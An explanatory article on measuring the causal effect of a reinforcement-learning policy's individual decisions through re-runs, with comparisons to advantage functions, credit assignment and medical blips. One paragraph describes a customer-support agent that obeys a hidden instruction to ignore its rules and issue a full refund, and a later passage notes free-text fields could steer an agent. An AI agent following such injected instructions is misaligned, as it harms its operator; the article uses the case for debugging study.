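# Ranking a Reinforcement-Learning Policy's Decisions by Their Causal Effect on Reward

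## What does it mean to rank a policy's decisions by their effect on reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. A policy for a video game may act thousands of times before the game ends with a single score, and often only some of those actions affect the score much. Ranking the policy's decisions by their causal effect on reward is a way to identify those actions. An analyst returns the game to an earlier moment, forces a different action there, and lets the trained policy play on to the end. If the score tends to drop, the original action helped. The analyst repeats this for each decision and ranks the decisions by the size of the drop.

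### States, returns and values

Researchers usually model a policy's environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. At each step, the policy receives the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which may be zero. A policy can be deterministic, always picking the same action in the same state, or stochastic, drawing the action from a probability distribution. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an ending such as reaching a goal or running out of time. A decision consists of the state at one step of an episode and the action the policy took in that state.

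"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The position of the pieces on a chessboard almost meets this condition, but a player may castle only if the king and rook have not yet moved, so the state must record that too. Re-running an episode from step 40 therefore requires restoring the whole state, including anything that does not show on the screen.

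The return is the total reward of an episode. Many authors discount it, which means that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step 10 adds only about 0.35 to it.

The environment is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can earn different returns from the same starting state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ averages over this randomness. It is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ makes all the choices. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would have chosen another action, and follows $\pi$ from then on. Suppose a policy in some state goes left three times out of four and right otherwise. If the action values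 are 8 for left and 4 for right, the state value is their weighted average, $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 7$.

Both quantities depend on the policy that chooses the later actions. A chess sacrifice can have a high action value for an expert but a low one for a beginner, who will not find the moves that justify it.

### The question and its origin

An episode of $n$ steps contains $n$ decisions. To find out which of them contributed to the reward and by how much, McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, proposed estimating each decision's causal effect on the reward and sorting the decisions by that estimate. They credit the idea of ranking a policy's decisions to Pouget and colleagues, who had used a statistical technique from software debugging. McNamee and Chockler added the causal measure.

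The method treats the policy as a black box. The analyst can give the policy a state and see which action it returns, but doesn't need to know how it was trained or how it works internally. The method therefore works the same way for a large neural network and a ten-line script. It does require an environment that can be returned to a past state and run again, which is easy in most simulators and mostly impossible with a hospital patient.

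McNamee and Chockler base their meaning of "causal" on the work of two philosophers, David Hume and David Lewis. They cite Hume's *Treatise* of 1739, but the relevant sentence comes from a later work of 1748, in which Hume wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). Hume did not develop the idea further. Lewis turned it into a theory in 1973, based on the notion of causal dependence. In this theory, event B causally depends on event A if B would not have occurred had A not occurred.

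To judge such a claim, Lewis considers the possible worlds in which the supposed cause is missing and asks what happens in the one most similar to the actual world. Usually, that world has the same history until just before the cause, when a small change prevents it, and everything afterwards follows the ordinary laws. The experiment uses nearly the same procedure. The analyst restores the state, changes the action and lets the environment run according to its own dynamics. In McNamee and Chockler's version, the cause is a decision in a given state and the effect is success in getting the reward.

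A yes-or-no test of dependence is too crude for most environments, however, because reward depends partly on luck. Lewis faced the same problem. If someone turns up a dial that sets how likely a bomb is to explode, and the bomb explodes, turning the dial was surely a cause, even though the bomb could have exploded anyway. Lewis therefore widened the definition to include causes without which the effect would have been much less likely. McNamee and Chockler go further and compare the expected return with the original action to the expected return with alternatives. This gives each decision a number, so the decisions can be ranked.

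Dependence does not cover everything people mean by causation. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees this and holds back, but would otherwise have fired and killed him. The first assassin caused the death, yet the death does not depend on that shot, because the dictator would have died anyway. Lewis handled such cases by counting one event as a cause of another when a chain of dependences links them. McNamee and Chockler's measure does not use chains, so a decision with a good substitute will score low even when it produced the reward in that episode. This probably suits most uses of a ranking, since the user cares about what would have gone differently. But a low score does not prove that a decision played no part.

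### What a ranking is for

McNamee and Chockler mainly wanted to make policies simpler. They suspect that many trained policies could be replaced by much simpler ones that do as well or nearly as well. They count a random choice as a simple one. If a policy can act at random in a state without losing much reward, its usual action there needs no explanation. Their "pruned policy" keeps the original actions in the top-ranked states and acts at random everywhere else, which requires no further training. They tested this on twenty small worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of grid-based test environments, in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava.

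Pruning makes a policy's success easier to explain. If a policy keeps its performance with nine tenths of its states pruned, a person who wants to understand its success can concentrate on the remaining tenth. This is a slightly strange notion of simplicity, since few engineers would want to deploy a robot that moves at random most of the time, and a run of the pruned policy may well look more confusing than a run of the original.

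A more everyday use of such a ranking is to decide which parts of an episode to study. Nobody can study every frame of a long episode with equal care, and the dramatic moments may not be the ones that determined the result. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) groups together the methods that identify an episode's critical steps and describes them as particularly valuable for debugging. When a policy fails, an engineer can use such a method to find the few steps where a different action might have prevented the failure.

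The same need has arisen with agents built on large language models, which carry out a task through a series of tool calls. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund the customer in full. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund and then issues it. The harm happens when the agent calls the refund tool, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. A safeguard placed only around the tool call doesn't address the decision that led to it. Reading the transcript is also an unreliable way to find the responsible step. Shah cites a benchmark published in 2025 on which language models identified that step with a best result of about 14%. Shah instead proposes intervening on a step, running the agent forward again and checking whether the outcome changes.

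### Saliency maps and credit assignment

Two better-known lines of research answer questions that are easily confused with this one. One produces saliency maps, which show what parts of its input a policy relied on when it chose an action. In the perturbation version, the researcher blurs one small patch of the game screen at a time and records how much the policy's output changes. The patches that made the most difference stand out on the map. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reproduces a map of this kind for a policy that plays Ms. Pac-Man and has just moved right. Darker elements counted more towards the choice. Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right are dark, while the icon for a remaining life is white.

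Such a map explains why the policy moved right, but it doesn't show whether moving right improved the score, because nobody plays the game on from there. A policy that must go round a pillar may choose its side because of a single pixel. The map will highlight that pixel even if both sides are equally short and the choice makes no difference to the score. An action can also save the whole episode while the policy's reasons for it remain obscure.

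Most research has addressed the first kind of question. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers, with a cutoff in 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Of these, 54 examine which features of a state led to an action, and 32 of those use saliency maps. Only 13 papers explain sequences, and just four of those try to find the most important elements within a sequence. A ranking of decisions would belong to this last group.

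Ranking decisions by their effect on reward is more closely related to credit assignment, the problem of dividing the credit for a result among the many decisions that came before it. Marvin Minsky raised this problem as early as 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a toy problem in which the agent has two actions in every state, but the first choice alone determines whether the reward comes. To learn well from such episodes, the agent has to work out that only the first choice deserves credit.

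Put like that, credit assignment and ranking address the same question, and their mathematics overlaps heavily. Pignatelli and colleagues name action values as a key stand-in for an action's influence, and a ranking relies on them too. But in credit assignment, the agent estimates influence in order to learn. It has to do so from limited experience while its policy is still changing, and the estimates are no longer needed once the policy has improved. A ranking is made for a person to read, after the policy has stopped changing, so it can make sense to use hundreds of re-runs to evaluate a single decision.

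*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey, calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models that reason through a problem and those that act over many turns. For coding agents, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) distinguishes scoring intermediate steps, which mainly serves to improve learning, from replacing one step and checking the final outcome, which explains that step's role in one run. The two can disagree, since a step that human annotators consistently judge to be defective may have no identifiable effect on how the run ends.

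### Two doors, a bridge and a detour

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal across a lava river and makes three decisions on the way, each between two actions.

| Decision | The policy's action | The other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At the doors | Take the left door, which leads to the bridge | Take the right door, which leads to the same bridge |
| 2. At the bridge | Cross | Fall into the lava, which ends the episode |
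| 3. On the far bank | Take the direct path, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 | Take a detour, which reaches the goal with probability 0.7 |

The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and it is not discounted, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal. The policy is deterministic and picks the actions in the middle column. In one recorded episode, it went through the left door, crossed the bridge, took the direct path and reached the goal.

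Which of the three decisions mattered most, and by how much? Someone who watches the recording could make a case for any of them. The agent had to go through a door to reach the bridge. At the bridge, the wrong action would have been fatal. The choice of path was the last of the three before the reward, and the only one after which the agent still needed luck.

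## How is the effect of one decision measured?

A decision's effect is the difference in average return between re-runs where the agent takes the policy's original action and re-runs where it takes a replacement.

### The re-run procedure

The policy has finished training and stays the same throughout.

1. Run the policy for one episode and save the complete state before each action.
2. Choose a step $t$ and restore the state saved before it.
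3. Force a replacement action, for instance one drawn at random from all the available actions. Let the policy choose every later action until the episode ends, and record the return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, with a new random draw each time, and average the returns.
5. Do the same with the action the policy originally took at step $t$.
6. Subtract the average for the replacements from the average for the original action. The result is the estimated decision effect.
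7. Go through all the other steps of the episode in the same way, then sort the decisions from the largest effect to the smallest.

A continuation is a run from a restored state to the end of the episode, and a factual re-run is a continuation that starts with the original action. Factual re-runs are needed because the recording of the original episode shows only one possible outcome of that action. In the lava river example, the agent reached the goal and earned 1, but this policy gets there only nine times in ten. An analyst who used that 1 as the comparison would credit every decision, even the choice of door, with an extra 0.1 that came from luck. If the agent had failed on the last stretch, the recorded return would have been 0, and all three decisions would have looked harmful.

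For an episode of 100 steps, running 50 continuations of each of the two kinds per step takes 10,000 continuations. They last about 50 steps on average, so studying one episode takes about half a million steps. The number of continuations needed for a ranking depends on the sampling error.

Researchers also use this experiment to improve policies rather than to explain them. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes a "vine" scheme that runs a policy, returns to some of the states it visited, tries several actions from each and lets the policy continue for a while. For the same number of samples, this gave much better estimates of how good an action was than ordinary runs did, but it took far more calls to the simulator. The paper applies the scheme to simulated robots that swim, hop and walk and to seven Atari games, so restoring states is practical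 in environments of that kind.

### From the definition to action values

McNamee and Chockler define the causal effect of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ as

$$C(s,a) = V^{\pi}_{t \leftarrow a}(s_0) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{rand}}(a' \mid s)\, V^{\pi}_{t \leftarrow a'}(s_0)$$

The first term is the expected return from the initial state $s_0$ when the agent follows the policy $\pi$ at every step except $t$, where it takes the action $a$. The second term replaces $a$ with a random action $a'$ and averages the expected return over all possible $a'$, weighting each by its probability under the random policy $\pi_{\text{rand}}$.

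The definition starts at the beginning of the episode, while the re-runs start in the middle. To see how the two fit together, suppose the episode has reached state $s$ at step $t$, and split its return into the part before that moment and the part after it:

$$G = \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1}\right) + \gamma^t\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots\right)$$

The agent has already earned the rewards in the first bracket. They are the same whichever action comes next, so they cancel in the subtraction. By the Markov property, the expected value of the second bracket depends only on the state, the action and the policy that makes the later choices, and that is exactly the action value $Q^\pi$. This leaves

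$$C(s,a) = \gamma^t\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{rand}}(a' \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a')\right)$$

The re-runs estimate the part in brackets if the analyst starts discounting at the restored state. The factor $\gamma^t$ makes no difference when $\gamma$ is 1, but otherwise it can change the ranking. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a decision at step 5 counts about 40 times as much as a decision at step 40 with the same bracketed value. Leaving the factor out ranks decisions by how much they mattered once the agent faced them.

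In the lava example there is no discounting, and each random replacement picks either of the two actions with probability one half.

| Decision | Value of the policy's action | Value of the other action | Average over replacements | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At the doors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2. At the bridge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3. On the far bank | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

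Crossing the bridge ranks first, the direct path second and the door last. The effect at the bridge is 0.45 rather than 0.9 because half of the random replacements are also "cross". Choosing the replacement action differently would change these numbers.

The action value of the policy's own choice is 0.9 in every row, so it can't rank the decisions by itself. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a chain of states. At each step the agent earns 1 for going up and 0 for going down, and either way it moves to the same next state. If the policy always goes up, the action values are 5 for up and 4 for down with five steps left, and 1 and 0 at the last step. The values shrink as the episode runs out, even though every choice matters equally, with a gap of 1 between the two actions at each step.

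An effect can also be negative. If the policy had taken the detour, its third decision would have had an effect of $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.10$. A ranking from largest to smallest puts such mistakes at the bottom, so an engineer looking for errors should start there.

### The advantage function

The bracketed formula closely resembles a quantity that many training algorithms use, the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

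The advantage is a decision effect whose replacement action is drawn from the policy itself, because the state value averages over the policy's own choices. Pan and colleagues argue that it counts as a causal effect. A causal effect compares what follows one action with what would have followed another, but with more than two actions it is unclear which other action to use. They propose comparing each action with what would normally have happened, meaning what follows from the policy's usual behaviour.

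In the earlier example of a policy that goes left three times out of four, the action values were 8 for left and 4 for right, and the state value was 7, so the advantages are $+1$ for left and $-3$ for right. Advantages always add up to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the replacement action is instead chosen uniformly at random, the average value is 6, and the effects are $+2$ for left and $-2$ for right.

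This baseline works well for training, where the question is whether to take an action more often than now. For ranking the decisions of a finished policy it has a serious flaw. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the state value equals the value of that action:

$$V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad A^\pi(s,\pi(s)) = 0$$

Every decision such a policy makes has an advantage of zero. In the lava example, crossing the bridge would tie with choosing a door.

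A little randomness in the policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the policy crosses the bridge 99% of the time and takes the direct path 90% of the time. The advantage is then about 0.009 for crossing and 0.02 for the direct path, so the direct path ranks higher. Crossing scores low because the policy almost always crosses. With uniform replacement, the effects are 0.44 for crossing and 0.10 for the direct path, so crossing ranks higher.

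Advantages are still useful for separating the policy's choices from luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Pan and Schölkopf later extended the approach by treating chance events as the moves of an imaginary second agent, "nature", with its own advantage function. The recorded lava episode earned 1, while the expected return was 0.9. All three of the policy's advantages are zero, so the extra 0.1 comes entirely from nature's moves.

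### A precursor in medicine

Biostatisticians worked on much the same measurement before researchers in explainable reinforcement learning did. A doctor treating a chronic illness makes a sequence of decisions, each based on how the patient has responded so far. In the 1990s, James Robins modelled the effect of a single treatment in such a sequence and called this effect a "blip". In the version presented in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025), the blip compares giving patients a treatment at stage $j$ and none afterwards with giving patients who have the same history no treatment from stage $j$ on.

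Robins extended the idea in 2004 by having both groups follow the best available rule after stage $j$, instead of going without treatment. McNamee and Chockler make the same comparison, with a frozen policy in place of the best rule and a random action in place of no treatment at stage $j$. Although both groups follow the same rule, their later treatments may differ, since patients who respond differently may need different care. Similarly, a policy may act differently after a replacement than it did in the original episode.

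The advantage function has a medical counterpart too. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, studied phone messages meant to help college students smoke and drink less. Their "blip" compares a fixed choice, such as sending a message now, with a choice drawn from the random rule that produced the data. Like advantages, these blips average to zero.

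### Why the analyst has to force the action

Biostatisticians can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment, so they usually compare different patients who received different treatments. Confounders can bias this comparison. A confounder is an unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from hockey. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability one half. A coach who studies match records sees where the player stood but not whether anyone was healthy. Half of the recorded shots from close range went in, so the coach might conclude that ordering a player near the goal to shoot would succeed half the time.

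A player ordered to shoot has a one in four chance of scoring. The recorded success rate is higher because only healthy players took shots, whereas the order also applies to injured players, who never score. The recorded rate therefore mixes the effect of shooting with the effect of being healthy enough to shoot.

The re-run procedure avoids this in two ways. The analyst picks the replacement action at random, so nothing in the situation can influence both the choice and the outcome. Both sets of continuations also start from the same restored state, including the parts that nobody observes, so a player who was injured in the original episode is injured in every re-run.

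Logs can be free of confounding. Schulte and Poupart prove that when the data include every cause of the agent's action, the average return after seeing an action in a given situation equals the average return after forcing it. An analyst who has recorded all of a policy's inputs meets this condition. But biostatisticians also require "positivity", which means that every treatment they want to compare has some chance of occurring in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given situation, so its logs contain no data on the alternatives, however many episodes they cover, and re-runs supply that data instead.

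### What the measurement assumes

If a policy carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next, the analyst has to restore that memory along with the game state. If the analyst wipes it instead, the policy acts as though the episode had just begun, and the measured effects don't apply to the policy as it was in the original episode.

The random number generator is an exception. If the analyst rewinds it along with everything else, every re-run has the same chance events, so a hundred re-runs of one action may be identical. To average over chance, the analyst needs fresh random numbers for each re-run. Keeping the chance events fixed instead shows what would have happened in this particular episode.

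The simulator also has to be accurate, especially in situations the policy normally avoids, because forced actions lead to them. Suppose the detour in the lava example succeeds 70% of the time in the simulator but 90% of the time in reality. The analyst would report an effect of 0.10 for the direct path when the real effect is zero, and more re-runs would not correct the error.

Freezing the policy matters because an action's value depends on which policy makes the later choices. If the policy keeps learning between the factual re-runs and the replacement runs, the comparison mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the training. The same problem arises when a company updates a language model while someone is testing an agent built on it.

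There is some evidence that a ranking may stay valid after further training. Pan and colleagues followed 3,072 pairs of states and actions while a policy learned a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. Advantages changed less from one update to the next than action values did. They expect this stability where all routes pass through a bottleneck such as a doorway, and less of it where early actions lead to different branches. The lava bridge is a bottleneck. Both doors lead to the same place, so the choice of door has an effect of zero no matter what the policy later learns to do on the bridge or beyond it. Their measurements cover advantages in only one small game, so they don't show that a ranking based on random replacements would be equally stable.

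Finally, the re-runs must not change anything outside the simulator. In Shah's example, the customer-support agent issues a refund. If the refund tool is connected to a real payment system, a hundred re-runs could pay the customer a hundred times. The measurement would also fail, because after the first re-run the order would already have a refund on it, so the second would start from a different state. Boruvka and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in medicine, where one person's treatment can affect other people's results, for instance through an app's social network. The analyst can replace the real tool with a simulated one, but then the measurement also depends on the accuracy of that simulation.

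### Gaps in the 2021 definition

McNamee and Chockler present their paper as preliminary work, and their definition leaves several choices to anyone who wants to reproduce the ranking.

The method defines the effect of an action at a time step, but it ranks states, and an agent can visit the same state several times. An analyst could replace the action on one visit only, or on every visit. Suppose an agent faces an open doorway and the replacement action is to turn left. If the analyst forces the turn once, the agent turns back and walks through, two steps late. If the analyst forces it on every visit, the agent turns left, turns back to the same state and has to turn left again, until time runs out. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the doorway decision appears nearly irrelevant or decisive.

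McNamee and Chockler say they follow a procedure similar to the one in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020). That paper uses the stricter rule. Once a random action has been drawn for a state, the agent takes it on every later visit in that episode. In the paper's MiniGrid task, the reward for reaching the goal falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 322 steps. Two wasted steps would lower the reward by less than 0.01, while an endless loop would lose all of it. Because the reward falls over time, a decision in the same square can also be worth more early in an episode than late, and a single score per state can't show that difference.

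The definition is also ambiguous because it writes the value from the initial state. The derivation above assumed that the agent had already reached state $s$, but the definition could also be read as an average over all episodes from $s_0$, including those that never reach $s$. The effect would then shrink in proportion to the chance of reaching $s$. If the agent comes to a dangerous bridge in one episode out of a hundred, and crossing it has an effect of 0.45, the weighted effect is only 0.0045. McNamee and Chockler mention that a ranking may put rare but important states near the top, which fits the unweighted reading better, but they don't say which one they used. When both the environment and the policy are deterministic, the two readings give the same effect for any state the agent reaches, because every episode from the same start passes through the same states.

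They also don't report how many re-runs they made, or whether they randomised other states at the same time. Pouget and colleagues randomised many states in each episode. They ran 5,000 episodes in MiniGrid, and each time the agent entered a new state, they switched that state to the default action with probability 0.2. This needs fewer episodes than testing one state at a time, but the policy no longer makes all the other choices while a given state is being tested.

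Randomizing the other decisions as well can change the ranking. For example, suppose an agent crosses a ledge by making ten decisions in a row, each between a safe step and a fatal one, and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Its policy always steps safely. If the analyst replaces one decision at a time with a uniform random choice, all ten have an effect of 0.5. If each of the other decisions also has a 0.2 chance of becoming random, the agent survives each later decision with probability 0.9, since half of the random steps are fatal. The last decision still has an effect of 0.5 because no decisions follow it. But the agent survives the nine decisions after the first with a probability of only about 0.39, so the first decision's effect drops to about 0.19. The early decisions look less important because the agent will probably fall later anyway, which would never happen under the original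 policy.

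## What should replace the chosen action?

A decision's effect depends on which action replaces the chosen one. A different replacement can change the effect's size, sign and place in the ranking.

Suppose a deterministic policy faces two states, A and B, with three actions each. In A, the policy's chosen action is worth 0.9, one alternative is also worth 0.9, and the other is fatal and worth 0. In B, the chosen action is worth 0.9 and both alternatives are worth 0.5. One step before A, the agent took the action that is the harmless alternative in A. One step before B, it took an action that is worth 0.5 in B.

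| Replacement | Effect in A | Effect in B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random action, original included | 0.30 | 0.27 | A |
| Uniform random action, original excluded | 0.45 | 0.40 | A |
| The previous action again | 0 | 0.40 | B |
| A fresh draw from the policy | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| The worst action | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |

Random replacement ranks A first because it can select the fatal action. Repeating the previous action ranks B first because the agent loses nothing in A by doing so. Both rankings are correct, since the first measures what the agent would lose by choosing at random and the second what it would lose by failing to change course.

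### Random actions

McNamee and Chockler draw the replacement from all the available actions, including the original. An analyst can also leave the original out, which measures the loss from doing something else. With $k$ actions in a state, the two versions differ by a constant factor:

$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a') = \frac{k-1}{k}\left(Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a')\right)$$

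Including the original action among the possible replacements doesn't change the ranking if every state has the same number of actions. In many board and card games, however, the number of legal moves varies. Suppose one state has two legal moves and the alternative reduces reward by 0.5, while another has ten and the alternatives reduce it by 0.4 on average. The effects are 0.50 and 0.40 if the original move is excluded, but 0.25 and 0.36 if it is included, so the ranking reverses.

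Averaging over many actions can also hide a rare danger. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a driver who could hit a wall by suddenly turning the wheel, while most other actions make little difference. If 19 of 20 actions, including the chosen one, are worth 0.9 and the last is worth 0, the effect under uniform replacement is only 0.045. A state where each of the 19 alternatives is worth 0.05 less than the chosen action would rank higher, at 0.0475. The paper suggests weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it. This helps if the policy is prone to swerving, but it would hide the danger even more for a good driver, who almost never swerves.

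The same paper measures a state's importance by the variance of its action values, which avoids choosing a replacement. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, show that this variance can be higher in a state where replacing the action does less harm. Suppose a policy picks an action worth 100, and the 20 alternatives are all worth −100. Replacing the action lowers the value by 200, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 values are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100 and the policy still picks the best action, a random replacement lowers the value by only about 100 on average, yet the variance doubles to about 3,667.

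Grushin and colleagues replace several actions in a row with random ones, which measures how much a longer lapse would reduce the reward. This suits fast games, where the agent can often correct a single wrong move immediately. The result describes a stretch of play rather than one decision.

### Repeating an action or using a fixed default

Pouget and colleagues mainly replaced the chosen action with a repeat of the previous one, which they consider a natural default for navigation. Whenever the policy chooses the same action twice in a row, the replacement equals the original and the effect is exactly zero. High effects can therefore occur only where the policy changes its action. Their map of scores for one MiniGrid run fits this pattern: scores are higher where the agent has to turn than where it walks straight ahead.

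If the default is to repeat the previous action, the same decision in the same state can count as important or irrelevant depending on how the agent got there, because the previous action is usually not part of the state. Suppose an agent stands at a junction facing north and has to turn left. If it got there by walking forward, repeating that action sends it into a wall, so the decision to turn left counts as important. If it had just turned left from facing east, repeating that action is the same as following the policy, so the decision counts as irrelevant.

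A fixed action can distort a ranking more visibly. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default were "move right", states where the pole leans left would seem more important than their mirror images, because a push to the right would topple a pole leaning left but straighten one leaning right.

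### Another draw or another policy

For language-model agents, Shah has the same model make the decision again from the same state. This measures whether the outcome depended on a choice the agent could easily have made differently. Like the advantage, it gives zero to a choice the agent always makes, so it would miss the customer-support agent's mistake if the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time. Shah's software also lets the user force a particular action or switch to another model from that step on.

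A reference policy, such as an older version of the agent or a simple hand-written rule, gives a more specific comparison. The effect then measures how much the policy's action improves on the one the reference would have taken in that state. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter, using a 13-step run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal. The paper's method replaces many combinations of decisions, but it still needs a baseline policy to supply the new actions.

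With a uniform random baseline, nearly all the steps got similar credit, because each had to go right. The credit tapered off after the door, where a random agent is increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. Li and colleagues then used a baseline that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door got almost no credit, because this baseline would have taken them too. The credit went to fetching the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

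The choice of replacement action can change even the sign of an effect. An action worth 0.7 has an effect of +0.2 compared with random actions worth 0.5 on average, but −0.2 compared with a reference action worth 0.9. The same issue arises in defining harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the user's outcome with the one they would have had under a default action. Prescribing a mediocre drug helps the patient if the default is no treatment, but harms them if the default is the best drug available.

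### The worst action and a corrected one

Replacing an action with the worst alternative measures how much reward a single mistake could lose, which is useful for deciding where a person should supervise the agent. The analyst has to test every alternative to find the worst one. Using the action that the policy rates lowest takes less computation, but Grushin and colleagues decided against this because the policy's rating can be wrong. If the lowest-rated action is harmless, the analyst will miss the danger of the others.

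After a failure, an engineer usually wants to know whether a better action would have prevented it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave language models records of other agents' failed runs in a simulated retail back office. Each model had to pick one step and propose one corrected action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the original action, so a positive score means the correction helped. This sign convention is the opposite of the one used for decision effects.

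In one 44-step run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation for late deliveries. Three models chose to intervene at step 34, each by looking up an order. Two picked the same order, and the agent succeeded in three of five continuations. The third picked a different order, and the agent succeeded in one of five. The agent never succeeded with the original action, so the scores were +60 and +20 points for the same step. With only five continuations each, chance could explain that gap. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times. With the original action it had succeeded in three of five, so the score was −60 points.

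This kind of score depends on the skill of whoever proposes the correction. A low score could mean that the step didn't matter, or that a good correction exists and nobody found it. A language-model agent also reads its own earlier actions, so a proposer could put advice in a free-text field, such as the reason for a refund, and influence every later decision. Canale and Soulis delete such fields before the action runs.

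### A test of two defaults

Pouget and colleagues used both repetition and random actions as defaults in their pruning experiments. For each, they looked for the smallest share of states in which the policy had to keep its own action to recover 90% of its original performance.

| Environment | Share of states needed, repeating | Share of states needed, random action |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 51% |
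| Phoenix | 30% | 20% |
| Pong | 21% | 40% |
| Breakout | 10% | 37% |
| Berzerk | 47% | Never recovered |
| Qbert | 40% | Never recovered |
| Riverraid | 95% | Never recovered |

This comparison covers 15 environments in which repetition had reached the 90% mark. With random actions, the share of states needed to reach that mark changed by at most 10 percentage points in eight environments and rose by 19 to 27 points in four. In the remaining three, the pruned policy never reached 90%. In RoadRunner, repetition recovered half the original performance with 28% of the states, while random actions never reached that level.

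The choice of default affects how large a share of its decisions a policy can do without. In Breakout, the policy needs its own action in nearly four times as many states when the default is random. Pouget and colleagues say the choice "has no effect on our conclusions", which is reasonable for their broadest conclusion, that many policies can do without a large share of their decisions.

The experiment also can't show whether the two defaults produce similar rankings. Pouget and colleagues always used the same default to rank the states and to run the pruned policy, so a worse result could come from a worse ranking or from more harmful default actions. Ranking with one default and pruning with the other, or comparing the ranked lists, would help separate these explanations.

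A more specific explanation for the three failures is that the pruned policy also takes the default action in states that never came up during the ranking. These are the only states where it still uses the default once its original action is restored in every ranked state. It falls short even then, which a bad ranking order can't explain.

### States the policy has never met

A replacement can take the agent somewhere it would never have gone by itself. If the policy didn't see such states in training, it may play badly from there, even when a good player could recover easily. The effect then partly measures the policy's poor recovery. Writing $Q^*(s,a')$ for the expected return when perfect play follows the replacement $a'$, the effect splits into two parts:

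$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a') = \left[Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')\right] + \left[Q^*(s,a') - Q^\pi(s,a')\right]$$

The second bracket is the reward lost because the policy recovers poorly from the replacement. Suppose the original action is worth 0.9. After the replacement, perfect play would still get 0.9, but the policy gets only 0.3. The second bracket then accounts for the entire effect of 0.6.

Agents can recover very poorly from states that another agent reached. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), trained agents took over simulated robots in the middle of each other's successful runs. With a two-legged robot, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own states and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent balanced in its own posture and had to correct the one it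 inherited. With a four-legged robot, which is easier to keep upright, the failure rate after a handover was only 3.5%.

A handover is a much bigger disturbance than one replaced action, so these figures probably overstate the problem for most re-runs. But small changes can also do damage. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every line on the board. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before the game began, and the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude even though it had slightly less to do. No replacement action could have produced that starting board. Agents coped better with being pushed off course by 10 or 20 random actions than with the most disruptive board changes.

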